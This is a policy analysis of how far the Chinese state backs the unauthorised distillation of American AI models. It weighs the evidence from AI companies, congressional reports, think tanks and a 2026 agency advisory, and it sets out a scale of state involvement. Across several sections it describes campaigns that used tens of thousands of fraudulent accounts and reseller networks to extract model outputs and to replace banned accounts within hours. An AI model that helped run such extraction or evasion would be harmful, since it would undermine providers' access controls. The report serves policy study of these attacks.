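# How far the Chinese state supports AI theft, and why its leaders' intentions are hard to assess

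## What is being taken, by whom, and what state support can mean

In February 2026 three American AI developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reported that outsiders were collecting their models' answers on a large scale to train models of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic named Chinese companies. By April the White House and a congressional committee had taken up the matter. Observers disagree about how far the Chinese state supports the practice and how much Chinese developers gain from it. Some see a national strategy backed by Beijing. Others think the companies act for themselves, and that Beijing knows and allows it. Still others regard the practice as ordinary in the industry and credit China's progress mostly to its own engineers.

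Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the technique to Google researchers in 2015. Helen Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. She points out that much distillation is authorised. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts so long as they are not building a competitor. The American companies object to unauthorised distillation, which breaks the provider's terms or gets round its access limits. Its targets are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

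### The reports of February 2026

The most detailed account came on 23 February from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and gave a count for each developer.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts aimed at |
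|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | multi-step coding, use of tools |

MiniMax thus accounts for roughly four fifths of the traffic, while DeepSeek, the company American politicians name most often, accounts for about one per cent. These shares are based on the number of exchanges and do not show how much each company benefited, since a few well-chosen prompts may be more useful than many dull ones.

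The people behind the campaigns hid their origin, but Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular company with "high confidence" and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It did not say whether the companies were acting on anyone else's behalf. It warned that distilled capabilities could flow to Chinese military and intelligence bodies, but did not claim that any of those bodies had ordered the campaigns. Outsiders can read Anthropic's description of its evidence but cannot inspect the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for export controls on chips. None of this makes its account wrong, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation.

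On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been used to get around its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI linked distillation largely to China and occasionally to Russia, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

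Google's report is weaker evidence of Chinese distillation than people often suggest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. It attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world and names no Chinese developer. Toner nonetheless counts Google among the companies that detected Chinese distillation. During 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-linked hacking groups it tracks, although several groups based in China used Gemini to help with ordinary hacking. This finding covers only what one company observed in one year, and it would not include undetected attacks.

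### What the taker ends up holding

Distillation is only one way to take something of value from an AI developer. Toner sorts the targets into the finished model and its three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware.

A finished model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to smuggle out of a company's network. Whoever has the file can run the model, alter it and build on it without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, though they still need chips to run it.

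Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models, such as the layout of a network, the order of the training steps, or an idea that turned out to work. A secret may be short enough to state in one sentence. In 2023 an intruder stole material of this kind from OpenAI's internal communications, and researchers take such knowledge with them when they change employers. Whoever obtains it learns what works and can avoid experiments that fail, but still needs the chips, data and engineering.

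Training data ranges from trillions of words gathered from the internet to examples that experts write by hand and rankings of one answer against another. Shortly before Toner testified in April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies such data to leading American developers. Distillation is another way to get training data. A developer sends prompts to a stronger model, collects the replies and trains its own model on them. Developers usually measure these replies in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each about a short word or part of one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also describes using the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the answers of the model in training.

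None of this copies a whole model, because the weights never leave the provider's computers. The taker collects the model's answers to prompts and uses them to train a second model, with its own weights, to respond in a similar way, chiefly on the kinds of task the prompts covered. Its developer must already have a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it further. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare the distiller to a restaurant owner who orders a rival's famous dish hundreds of times until he has worked out the recipe. The comparison is a good one, partly because the owner does not get the rival's kitchen and has to be able to cook. They add that fitting another model's outputs into one's own training is a research problem, and that the resulting model does not always improve. The most important measure is the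 counterfactual gain, meaning what a developer can do with the material that it could not have done without it. Estimates of that gain differ widely.

Chip designs are the most sensitive hardware secrets, but they are of limited use to anyone without a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs nearly all of those. Much of what Linwei Ding took from Google concerned its own AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

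Chip diversion means getting export-controlled AI chips, or the use of them, to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. The buyer gains computing power, not secrets, and can use it for any training, including distillation. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the American law and security policy journal Just Security, reports that a senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believes DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. The article does not show that any court has tested this claim. The rules on which chips can lawfully be sold to China also change. In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese commercial buyers and began reviewing them case by case.

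### Broken terms, stolen secrets and forbidden exports

American officials and companies tend to call all of this theft. The law divides it up.

A customer who trains a competing model on a provider's outputs, against the terms of service, breaks a contract. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said the activity they reported violated their terms. A provider can close the accounts and sue, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime.

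Trade-secret theft also requires that the information have value because it is secret, that the owner take reasonable steps to guard it, and that the taker get it by improper means. If the taker intends to benefit a foreign government, American law treats the act as economic espionage, a more serious offence. Stolen weights and internal documents fit the definition of trade-secret theft well, but model outputs fit it badly because the provider sells them to customers every day. Wildeford and Bearman want the US government to use a trade-secrets statute to sanction the distillers, but even they call that reading of the law novel. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, a court might find that the developer acquired a trade secret by improper means. Just Security says the law on unauthorised computer access may be a more direct fit, because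 the distillers used fraudulent credentials. It also reports that Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urged Congress in 2025 to make intentional distillation against a provider's terms a crime, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

Export-control law restricts where a product can go, and breaking it need not involve theft. A smuggler may pay full price for a chip and still commit an offence by shipping it to a forbidden buyer. These rules largely do not cover access to a model over the internet. CNAS notes that the Commerce Department bureau that runs them does not currently treat such access as a controlled item. The bureau can place a foreign company on its Entity List with only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company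 controlled goods. A listing is therefore an administrative judgement that falls well short of a court verdict.

Some critics object to the word "theft" on other grounds. American developers trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without asking, and copyright suits over this continue. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, answered Anthropic's report by calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the distillers evaded access restrictions through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can take American developers to court in the United States. This reply is strong on how the distillers gained access but less convincing on the copying itself, because both practices involve training on someone else's text without permission. "Theft" is best kept for the accusers' claim and for conduct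 that a court has judged. "Taking" and "unauthorised distillation" cover the rest without prejudging it.

### Who might be acting for the state

"China" can refer to several bodies with different powers and interests. The leadership of the Communist Party, under Xi Jinping, sets national goals. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, recruits informants abroad and conducts cyber-espionage. The People's Liberation Army answers to the party and has its own hacking units. It is also a customer of Chinese AI firms. CNAS describes an army psychological warfare unit that works with a Chinese firm on a system built on DeepSeek's models. Using those models does not necessarily mean the army had any say in how DeepSeek trained them.

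Two economic ministries recur in the dispute. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes and promotes industrial plans, while the Ministry of Commerce handles trade and China's own export controls. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews public chatbots and polices what they may tell users. Its rules may explain why DeepSeek, according to Anthropic's report, prompted Claude for politically safe answers about dissidents and party leaders. A company that has to satisfy a censor has a commercial reason to want such answers, so it could have sought them without any official asking. Local governments compete to attract AI companies with subsidies, investment funds and data centres.

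The companies that Anthropic named are private, but CNAS cites two Chinese laws from 2017, on national intelligence and on cybersecurity, that oblige all organisations to cooperate with the security services. The state could therefore demand whatever a developer has taken, though the laws do not show whether it has ever done so.

### Seven levels of state involvement

Because so many bodies are involved, it is useful to divide "state support" into seven levels. In the examples, Firm A is an imaginary Chinese developer that trains its model on the outputs of an American one, against the provider's terms.

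1. Unawareness: no state body knows. Two engineers at Firm A start the project and tell only their manager.
2. Awareness: some state body knows. An analyst at the industry ministry infers the practice from one of Firm A's technical papers and puts it in a report, which has yet to reach anyone with power over the firm.
3. Tolerance: a body that could stop the practice knows of it and chooses not to. The American provider sends the internet regulator a complaint with evidence, and the regulator files it and does nothing.
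4. General encouragement: officials press for results and do not ask about methods. A province offers a prize to the first local company to match a certain American model, and Firm A wins it.
5. Material support: a state body gives money, computing power or protection for the taking itself. A city government pays Firm A's bill for the foreign outputs and knows what it is paying for.
6. Direction: a state body decides what to take. A ministry hands Firm A a list of capabilities to extract and a deadline.
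7. Taking by state agencies themselves: intelligence officers copy the weights from an American laboratory and give Firm A the file.

Evidence for one level does not establish the next. The prize in the fourth example shows that the province wanted a strong model, but not whether anyone there knew how Firm A had built it. Officials can give general encouragement without any awareness of how a model was made. Similarly, a subsidy for a data centre is not by itself material support for distillation, and the party leadership may never have heard what one regulator knows.

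Public argument easily confuses the actions of Chinese companies with those of the party or the state. OpenAI's memo about the accounts of DeepSeek employees, as the press reported it, concerned a company, but John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, responded by blaming the party: "this is part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill". CNAS is more careful, but it too reads the resemblance between the three campaigns in Anthropic's report as a sign of "sustained, possibly coordinated efforts". The campaigns could also resemble one another because competitors copied each other, and coordination among companies would not by itself show that a ministry was in charge. An April 2026 memorandum from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is worded more narrowly, accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China"; American agencies returned to the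 subject in an advisory that September. CNAS's own term, "adversarial distillation", covers any developer under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, so applying it to a Chinese company does not imply that the state was involved.

Scales of this kind come from the study of cyberattacks. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, proposed a "spectrum of state responsibility" that runs from attacks a government prohibits to attacks its own forces carry out. He argued that policymakers often need to know who is to blame more than who carried out an attack, and that they should hold nations responsible for major attacks from their territory. The European think tank interface uses his spectrum and counts everything from encouragement upwards as "state-backed". That definition would cover both the case of the province's prize and that of the intelligence officers' stolen file.

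International law sets a much higher bar for state responsibility. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-affairs institute, sets out the rules in a study of Russia's use of outside hackers, and considers them relevant to any state. The acts of a state's own organs count as the state's. A private group's acts count if it follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice requires "effective control". Tolerance or gentle encouragement is not enough, nor is funding alone. A government can also become responsible afterwards by adopting the conduct as its own, but not just by approving of it. Of the seven levels, only direction and taking by state agencies would clearly make an act China's in law, and someone would still have to show that the act broke an international obligation.

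Under a weaker standard, known as due diligence, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. This could in principle apply to a state that only tolerates such operations. Many governments regard the standard as binding, but Chatham House notes that the United States is among those that do not accept it as customary law. Washington is therefore poorly placed to accuse Beijing of a legal breach for tolerance alone.

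## The view that Beijing backs the taking as national strategy

Three organisations made the fullest case for state backing in the spring of 2026. The House Select Committee on China published the official version, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), on 16 April, the day of its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) came out the same day and went further than the committee. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at the hearing, works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. CNAS followed in June and takes some of its evidence from the committee, so these are not three separate investigations.

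The argument for this view combines several facts. The Communist Party treats AI as central to its rivalry with the United States, but American export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips. The Chinese state has a long record of covertly acquiring foreign technology, and its laws oblige every company to help the security services. Several rival Chinese developers collect the outputs of American models in much the same way, and the Chinese army and police use the resulting models. No single fact proves state backing, but a government with so much to gain and so much power over its companies seems unlikely to be uninvolved. That suspicion is a reasonable starting point, but each fact strengthens it only to the extent that the fact would be less likely if the companies were acting only for themselves.

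### How much state involvement each one claims

The House Select Committee on China calls the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed". "Strategically directed" suggests direction by the state, but the committee names no ministry, official or party body that directed anyone. "State-adjacent" is vaguer and could describe almost any large Chinese company. In its headline findings, the committee names "China" as the actor, but the text beneath them describes the acts of Chinese firms, resellers and researchers. The committee says it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that includes conduct existing law does not clearly cover.

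CNAS writes that the party is "pursuing every means to strengthen its AI ecosystem". It says that the party and Chinese developers have, between them, tried to get round the chip controls by finding more computing power, by industrial espionage and by distillation. CNAS is therefore claiming at least that the party gives general encouragement. Its phrase "possibly coordinated" suggests that the party also directs the activity, without asserting it. CNAS proposes sanctions on intermediaries first, and then on developers if they persist.

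Mahmood makes the strongest claim, that Chinese developers run their campaign with the "support and contribution" of the party's national security apparatus, which amounts to material support. He also claims that state agencies themselves carry out espionage. Soon afterwards he writes only that the developers "often" have the party's backing. His pages on distillation give no example of a state body funding, protecting or ordering it. He describes state involvement in his passages on spies, hackers and subsidies, and links these to distillation by proposing that all these methods "should be viewed as a coordinated campaign".

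### Ambition, chips and the record of spying

There is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI. The House Select Committee on China cites national plans from 2015 onwards and an April 2025 Politburo study session, at which Xi called on China to master core AI technologies and build hardware and software that it completely controls. According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It is less clear what Chinese leaders want AI for. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the committee in April 2026 that their goal is to put AI to use, not to reach artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most mental work (Chan, 2026).

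The chip shortage is also real. According to the committee, Huawei's leading AI chip is roughly equal to Nvidia's older H100, and American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power in the United States and 14 per cent in China. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese owners together have a fifth as much computing power as Google. These two comparisons almost certainly measure different things, since Google is only one of several large American owners, but either one implies a wide gap.

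China's shortage of computing power gives the state and Chinese companies the same motive to distil American models. As CNAS explains, distillation uses American computers to generate training data, so a Chinese developer needs less computing power of its own. A firm in a crowded market would want that advantage even without instructions from Beijing. The shortage therefore helps to explain why Chinese firms distil, but it does little to show what role the state plays. Mahmood's argument from timing has the same limitation. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025, and he takes this as a sign of a repeated cycle of distillation and release. Even if he is right, the companies could be doing all of this without the state.

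The closest thing to an open statement of strategy concerns lawful imports. The House Select Committee on China writes that Beijing has been open about why it wants Nvidia's chips, and quotes Wei Shaojun: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better". However, Wei is vice chairman of an industry association and does not speak for the government. The purchases themselves are better evidence of government involvement, because Beijing reportedly approved orders of Nvidia's H200 by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. None of the three accounts describes a comparable approval for distillation.

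China's record of covert acquisition is stronger evidence. Mahmood's best example is Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited insiders at American and French aviation companies between about 2013 and 2018 and coordinated hacking against related firms. An American jury convicted him in 2021. In his case, a state agency directed the people who did the taking to benefit an industry that Beijing cared about, as it plainly cares about AI.

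Still, the record is more relevant to spying than to distillation. Xu's campaign needed recruits inside the companies, whereas a developer can collect model outputs with bought accounts and its own research team. Mahmood's AI cases are also less clear than Xu's. Mahmood writes that Linwei Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers to take Google's secrets, but the committee, describing the same conviction, mentions only Ding's secret job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. Mahmood cites Salt Typhoon as an example of industrial espionage by hackers, but by his own account this Chinese group spied on American politicians and intelligence agencies, which is ordinary work for a spy service. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that China will use a range of intelligence techniques to take AI technology (Defense One, 2026). Their forecast may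 well be right, but it isn't evidence of what China has already done.

### What the National Intelligence Law obliges

The legal argument rests mainly on two articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the military require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Article 12 also lets these agencies form cooperative relations with organisations and entrust work to them. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

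The National Intelligence Law formally limits what the agencies can do. Articles 8 and 19 require them to act lawfully and respect the legitimate interests of organisations, and Article 27 lets a company complain about abuses. But the complaint goes to other authorities of the same state, and a Chinese AI developer seems very unlikely to risk its future on one. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017), published a few weeks after the law passed, called the obligations it imposes "ill-defined and open-ended". Article 2 lists economic development among the interests that intelligence work protects, so an agency could probably bring commercial technology within the law's scope.

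On this reading, DeepSeek could hardly refuse if the Ministry of State Security demanded a dataset distilled from Claude. But neither article orders companies to acquire foreign technology. The duty of secrecy also bars a company from disclosing a demand for data, so it is hard to find out whether an agency has ever made one, and a company's silence is weak evidence either way.

The law also covers every company and citizen in China, so it cannot show that the distillers in particular are agents of the state. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China, infers that they are likely Chinese nationals, and argues that Article 7 leaves them "little choice but to comply". Some of them will have become citizens of other countries. For a researcher living in California, the danger comes less from the statute than from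 pressure by Chinese agents, which Mahmood says occurs. The American government's counterintelligence centre is more cautious about the law's reach. NCSC (2023) warned that Chinese security laws "may" compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms inside China to help with intelligence work.

### Similar campaigns and shared suppliers

CNAS finds it striking that three companies seeking different capabilities followed "a similar playbook". They used proxy services with large networks of fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic.

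Everything on that list is a way of getting access, and resellers known as transfer stations sell Chinese customers access to American models that the providers do not offer in China. CNAS itself identifies these stations as the networks behind the campaigns in Anthropic's report, and notes that they serve a broad customer base. The House Select Committee on China reports that two free programs, One API and New API, do much of the routing, and that programmers had copied and modified them about 11,000 times on GitHub. The committee also describes one operator, Chatfire, that supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day, and another, CloseAI, that advertises "model distillation training" and includes the cost of banned accounts in its prices, along with card fees and bandwidth. Two developers that had never been in contact could both buy from such sellers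 and leave the same traces.

The link between these sellers and the three developers is uncertain. The committee has not confirmed that the American providers traced abuse to each service it names. It also states as fact that CloseAI serves Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading state universities, but its source is CloseAI's own website. Even if these are customers, they may buy access for many purposes besides distillation.

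In ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens in China*, the researcher Zilan Qian argues that American accounts misread the grey market for Claude access. The market operates in public on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, and community lists rank the sellers by price and reliability. It sells Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price and serves far more people than the staff of a few laboratories. Yet Qian notes that the sellers are technically illegal in China, where AI services must register and pass a security assessment. If the state had organised access for its favoured developers, they probably wouldn't depend on a market that its own rules forbid. The authorities leave the market open, but this is better evidence that they tolerate it than that they coordinate it.

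Engineers who change jobs can spread methods too. In an interview cited by CNAS, a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread among Chinese developers. If so, many engineers will know how to do it and will take that knowledge to their next employer. Staff moves are an ordinary way for rivals to end up using similar methods, though nobody has shown that such moves explain these three campaigns.

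The three developers' choice of targets is weak evidence of coordination. Their different priorities look a little like a division of labour, but Moonshot and MiniMax both sought coding and tool use, and a planner would try to avoid such duplication. Pooled datasets, a common funder or a shared list of prompts would be much stronger evidence. CNAS wants the National Security Agency to tell American companies about patterns of coordination and the "state linkages" behind disguised accounts, which implies that the companies don't already know about them.

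### State-owned carriers

The House Select Committee on China also bases its argument on state ownership of the networks. It says the relay operators it identified all send their traffic over China Telecom and China Unicom, which the Chinese state owns. The US Federal Communications Commission revoked China Telecom's authority to operate in the United States in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022. The committee concludes that bodies that answer to the Chinese state can access "every prompt, output, and usage pattern" on these networks. CNAS repeats the finding more cautiously, saying it applies to "at least some" of the traffic.

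The committee's account of the routes relies on the relay operators' web pages and on hosting companies' descriptions of their connections into China. This evidence is weak, but the conclusion is probably right, because China's main carriers are all state-owned and it would be surprising if the traffic went any other way. Ordinary traffic, such as a student's homework or a foreign bank's email, crosses the same networks.

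Internet services normally encrypt their connections, so a carrier can see which computers are communicating, when and how much, but not the text of prompts and outputs. The relay operator often can read a prompt, because it receives the prompt and passes it on. CNAS acknowledges that intermediaries which only route traffic "may see little", which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that prompts and outputs reach entities answerable to the party. An agency that wanted the text would do better to approach the relay operator or the developer.

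The state would have the legal means to watch the carriers' traffic. In addition to the National Intelligence Law, Article 41 of the counter-espionage law obliges telecom and internet companies to assist state security organs that are investigating espionage, according to the text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The American regulator judged China Telecom "highly likely to be forced to comply with Chinese government requests". These laws and the regulator's judgment concern what would happen once an agency asked. If the security services do watch the traffic closely, they are probably aware that distillation is going on. That would not make the carriers' service a form of material support, since they carry traffic for every paying customer. The committee asked both carriers for information in March 2025 and subpoenaed them in April after they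 refused to respond.

### Military customers and state subsidies

Nobody seriously disputes that the Chinese army uses Chinese AI models. Just Security cites dozens of army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of nearly 3,000 AI-related military contracts. The study found regular pathways from commercial laboratories to the military under "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. American officials have also said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations. The House Select Committee on China goes further, claiming that military, intelligence and police programmes "systematically" absorb capabilities that firms acquired by fraud. Its supporting note cites a narrower study, of how the army and police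 use DeepSeek.

The contracts matter a great deal for the danger, but they are much weaker as evidence of state backing. An army that runs DeepSeek's models benefits from whatever DeepSeek learned from American ones, whether or not any officer knew of it. But anyone can download the models, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish the weights. According to CNAS, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer these developers' models on their cloud platforms, and nobody infers from this that the American companies helped with the distillation.

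If DeepSeek actively helped the military, as the officials allege, that would show a closer relationship than a download does. But it would still be the company helping the state, and for the theory to hold, the state must have helped the company. If the army had signed a contract before training began, and had specified capabilities that DeepSeek then extracted from Claude, that would be good evidence that the state directed the extraction. Buying a model after its release would not be, because any customer can do that. At most, the prospect of military sales might encourage developers to take shortcuts.

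The evidence that the state helps AI companies in general is firmer. Mahmood lists subsidies that cover up to half the electricity costs of large data centres, vouchers for computing power, and a plan to link public and private data centres in a national network. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, find that DeepSeek has benefited from government recognition and support. Cheap electricity helps a company with everything it does, so none of this is material support for the taking itself.

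Mahmood adds that the state has made DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports. If so, this may be better evidence than the subsidies that officials know how DeepSeek trains its models, since they would be following the company closely enough to restrict its researchers' travel.

Mahmood describes these measures as early steps towards nationalisation. Under full nationalisation, he says, state hackers could work with a national AI project, and researchers could tell the intelligence services which American secrets to collect. He presents this as a future danger, but much of it should already exist if the campaign were as unified as he claims. He also asks for a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, to establish how far the state supports the taking, what each kind of theft yields and what China's leaders intend.

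## The view that companies take and Beijing knows and allows it

In its published statements, the American government claims less than Mahmood does. Between April and September 2026, the White House and three security agencies accused Chinese companies, in growing detail, of distilling American models without permission. They wrote far less about the Chinese state, claiming at most that it was probably aware. People who hold the middle view go further. They think Chinese developers distil because it is profitable, and that officials who could stop them choose not to. The American statements give this view authority, but most of the public evidence for it comes from a Reuters investigation in November 2026.

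### What Washington has claimed

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In its central sentence, quoted by Lawfare, he accuses "foreign entities, principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He named no company, as Defense One (2026) noted. The phrase "principally based in China" gives only a location, and could equally describe a private developer, a state laboratory or a lone reseller.

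Kratsios also called the campaigns "coordinated", in a sentence about "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" that Asia Times reproduces. He probably meant that the accounts were run together, not that Beijing coordinated the campaigns. Anthropic had used the same word for the many accounts that Moonshot alone was running.

Some press coverage missed these distinctions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* opened with "China-backed actors". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that the government had found that China itself was running the campaigns. Neither description matches Kratsios's sentence, and anyone who knew the memo only from such reports would think the White House had endorsed the theory that the state backs the campaigns.

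In July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, whose cheap Kimi models were attracting American customers, of copying Anthropic's Fable model. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, he distinguished legitimate distillation, which "plays a vital role" in open innovation, from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when "PRC firms" stole intellectual property. The US Trade Representative and a senior State Department official made similar accusations. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

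In the statements that Axios quotes, nobody blames the Chinese government. American officials had little need to, because the penalties they were threatening fall on companies. The penalties in a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before NSTM-4 do too. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the bill would create a public list of entities responsible for such distillation and authorise sanctions against them. To punish Moonshot, an official has to show what the company did, but not what Beijing knew. The lack of blame is therefore only weak evidence that the state was uninvolved.

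The fullest accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued on 8 September by three US agencies. They were the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, and the FBI, which investigates espionage. The agencies named six companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. They listed the American models that individual companies had targeted and called distillation the core of the six companies' development. They mentioned the Chinese government only in two short phrases.

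### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies write in their summary that the six companies extracted billions of tokens "likely with Chinese government awareness". They later write that China's AI sector turned to "a comprehensive distillation strategy", and did so "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government".

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. "Almost certainly", the phrase in the 2025 judgement about China's ambition to lead in AI, means 95 to 99 per cent. If the advisory uses this scale, its judgement leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the Chinese government did not know. But CISA is not an intelligence agency, and the advisory is guidance for the people who defend American companies' systems, so "likely" may carry only its everyday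 sense. Under the directive, analysts should also explain how confident they are in a judgement, separately from how probable they think it is, but the agencies attach no level of confidence to either phrase.

The probability of 55 to 80 per cent is also hard to interpret, because "Chinese government awareness" could mean anything from one official knowing that companies were training on American outputs to the party leadership knowing about the fraudulent accounts. It would be surprising if the first were untrue, but the second is a much bigger claim.

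On the seven-level scale, the agencies have asserted only that Beijing is aware of the distillation, which is a lower level than tolerance or direction. But they have not ruled out direction, since a government that ordered the distillation would also be aware of it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. This is a fair summary of the middle view, but it goes beyond both of the agencies' phrases, which don't mention encouragement or say that Beijing did not direct the practice.

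The agencies give no evidence alongside either phrase. The trade publication SecureWorld reviewed the techniques and recommendations in the advisory in detail in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. It describes the government's awareness as "an inference rather than a documented finding".

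The NSA would hardly publish an intercepted message from a Chinese ministry in a document that anyone may share, so the lack of published evidence is at most a weak sign that none exists. Without that evidence, though, outsiders have to take the word "likely" on trust.

Some of the evidence about the companies is probably not independent of what their accusers had already published. SecureWorld reports that the agencies cite MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, a switch Anthropic had described in February. Anthropic identified Moonshot by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and MiniMax partly by comparing the timing of the campaign with the company's product plans. This is good evidence about the companies, but requests to an American provider can't show what an official in Beijing knew. For that, the agencies would need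 a different kind of source, such as an informant or an intercept.

Diplomacy may also have affected the wording. Kratsios sent his memo a month before President Trump was due in Beijing, and the advisory came out in the same month that Xi was due to visit the United States, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, which also reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations. A government about to host Xi might soften what it says about his state, or sharpen its accusations to gain an advantage in the talks. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger, so the choice of "awareness" over a stronger or weaker word is less informative than it looks.

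### The dates in the case against DeepSeek

The advisory's account of how DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 cannot be right as written. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train them, but they date R1 to early 2025, when most of the twelve models did not yet exist.

| Period | American models on the list that came out | DeepSeek's releases |
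|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 |
| January to April 2025 | Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, "GPT-4 Nano" | R1, V3-0324 |
| May and June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1-0528 |
| July and August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2 |

The twelfth entry, "GPT-4 Mini", does not exactly match any OpenAI product and could mean a model from 2024 or one from April 2025. "GPT-4 Nano" is presumably GPT-4.1 nano. The original R1, released on 20 January 2025, could therefore have drawn on at most three of the twelve. The list does not include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivalled.

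Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of the puzzle. R1-0528, a May 2025 update tested by NIST (2025), the American standards institute, could have learned from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews. V3.2, released that December, could have learned from everything on the list. If the agencies meant "R1 and V3" as two families of models, DeepSeek could have used all twelve.

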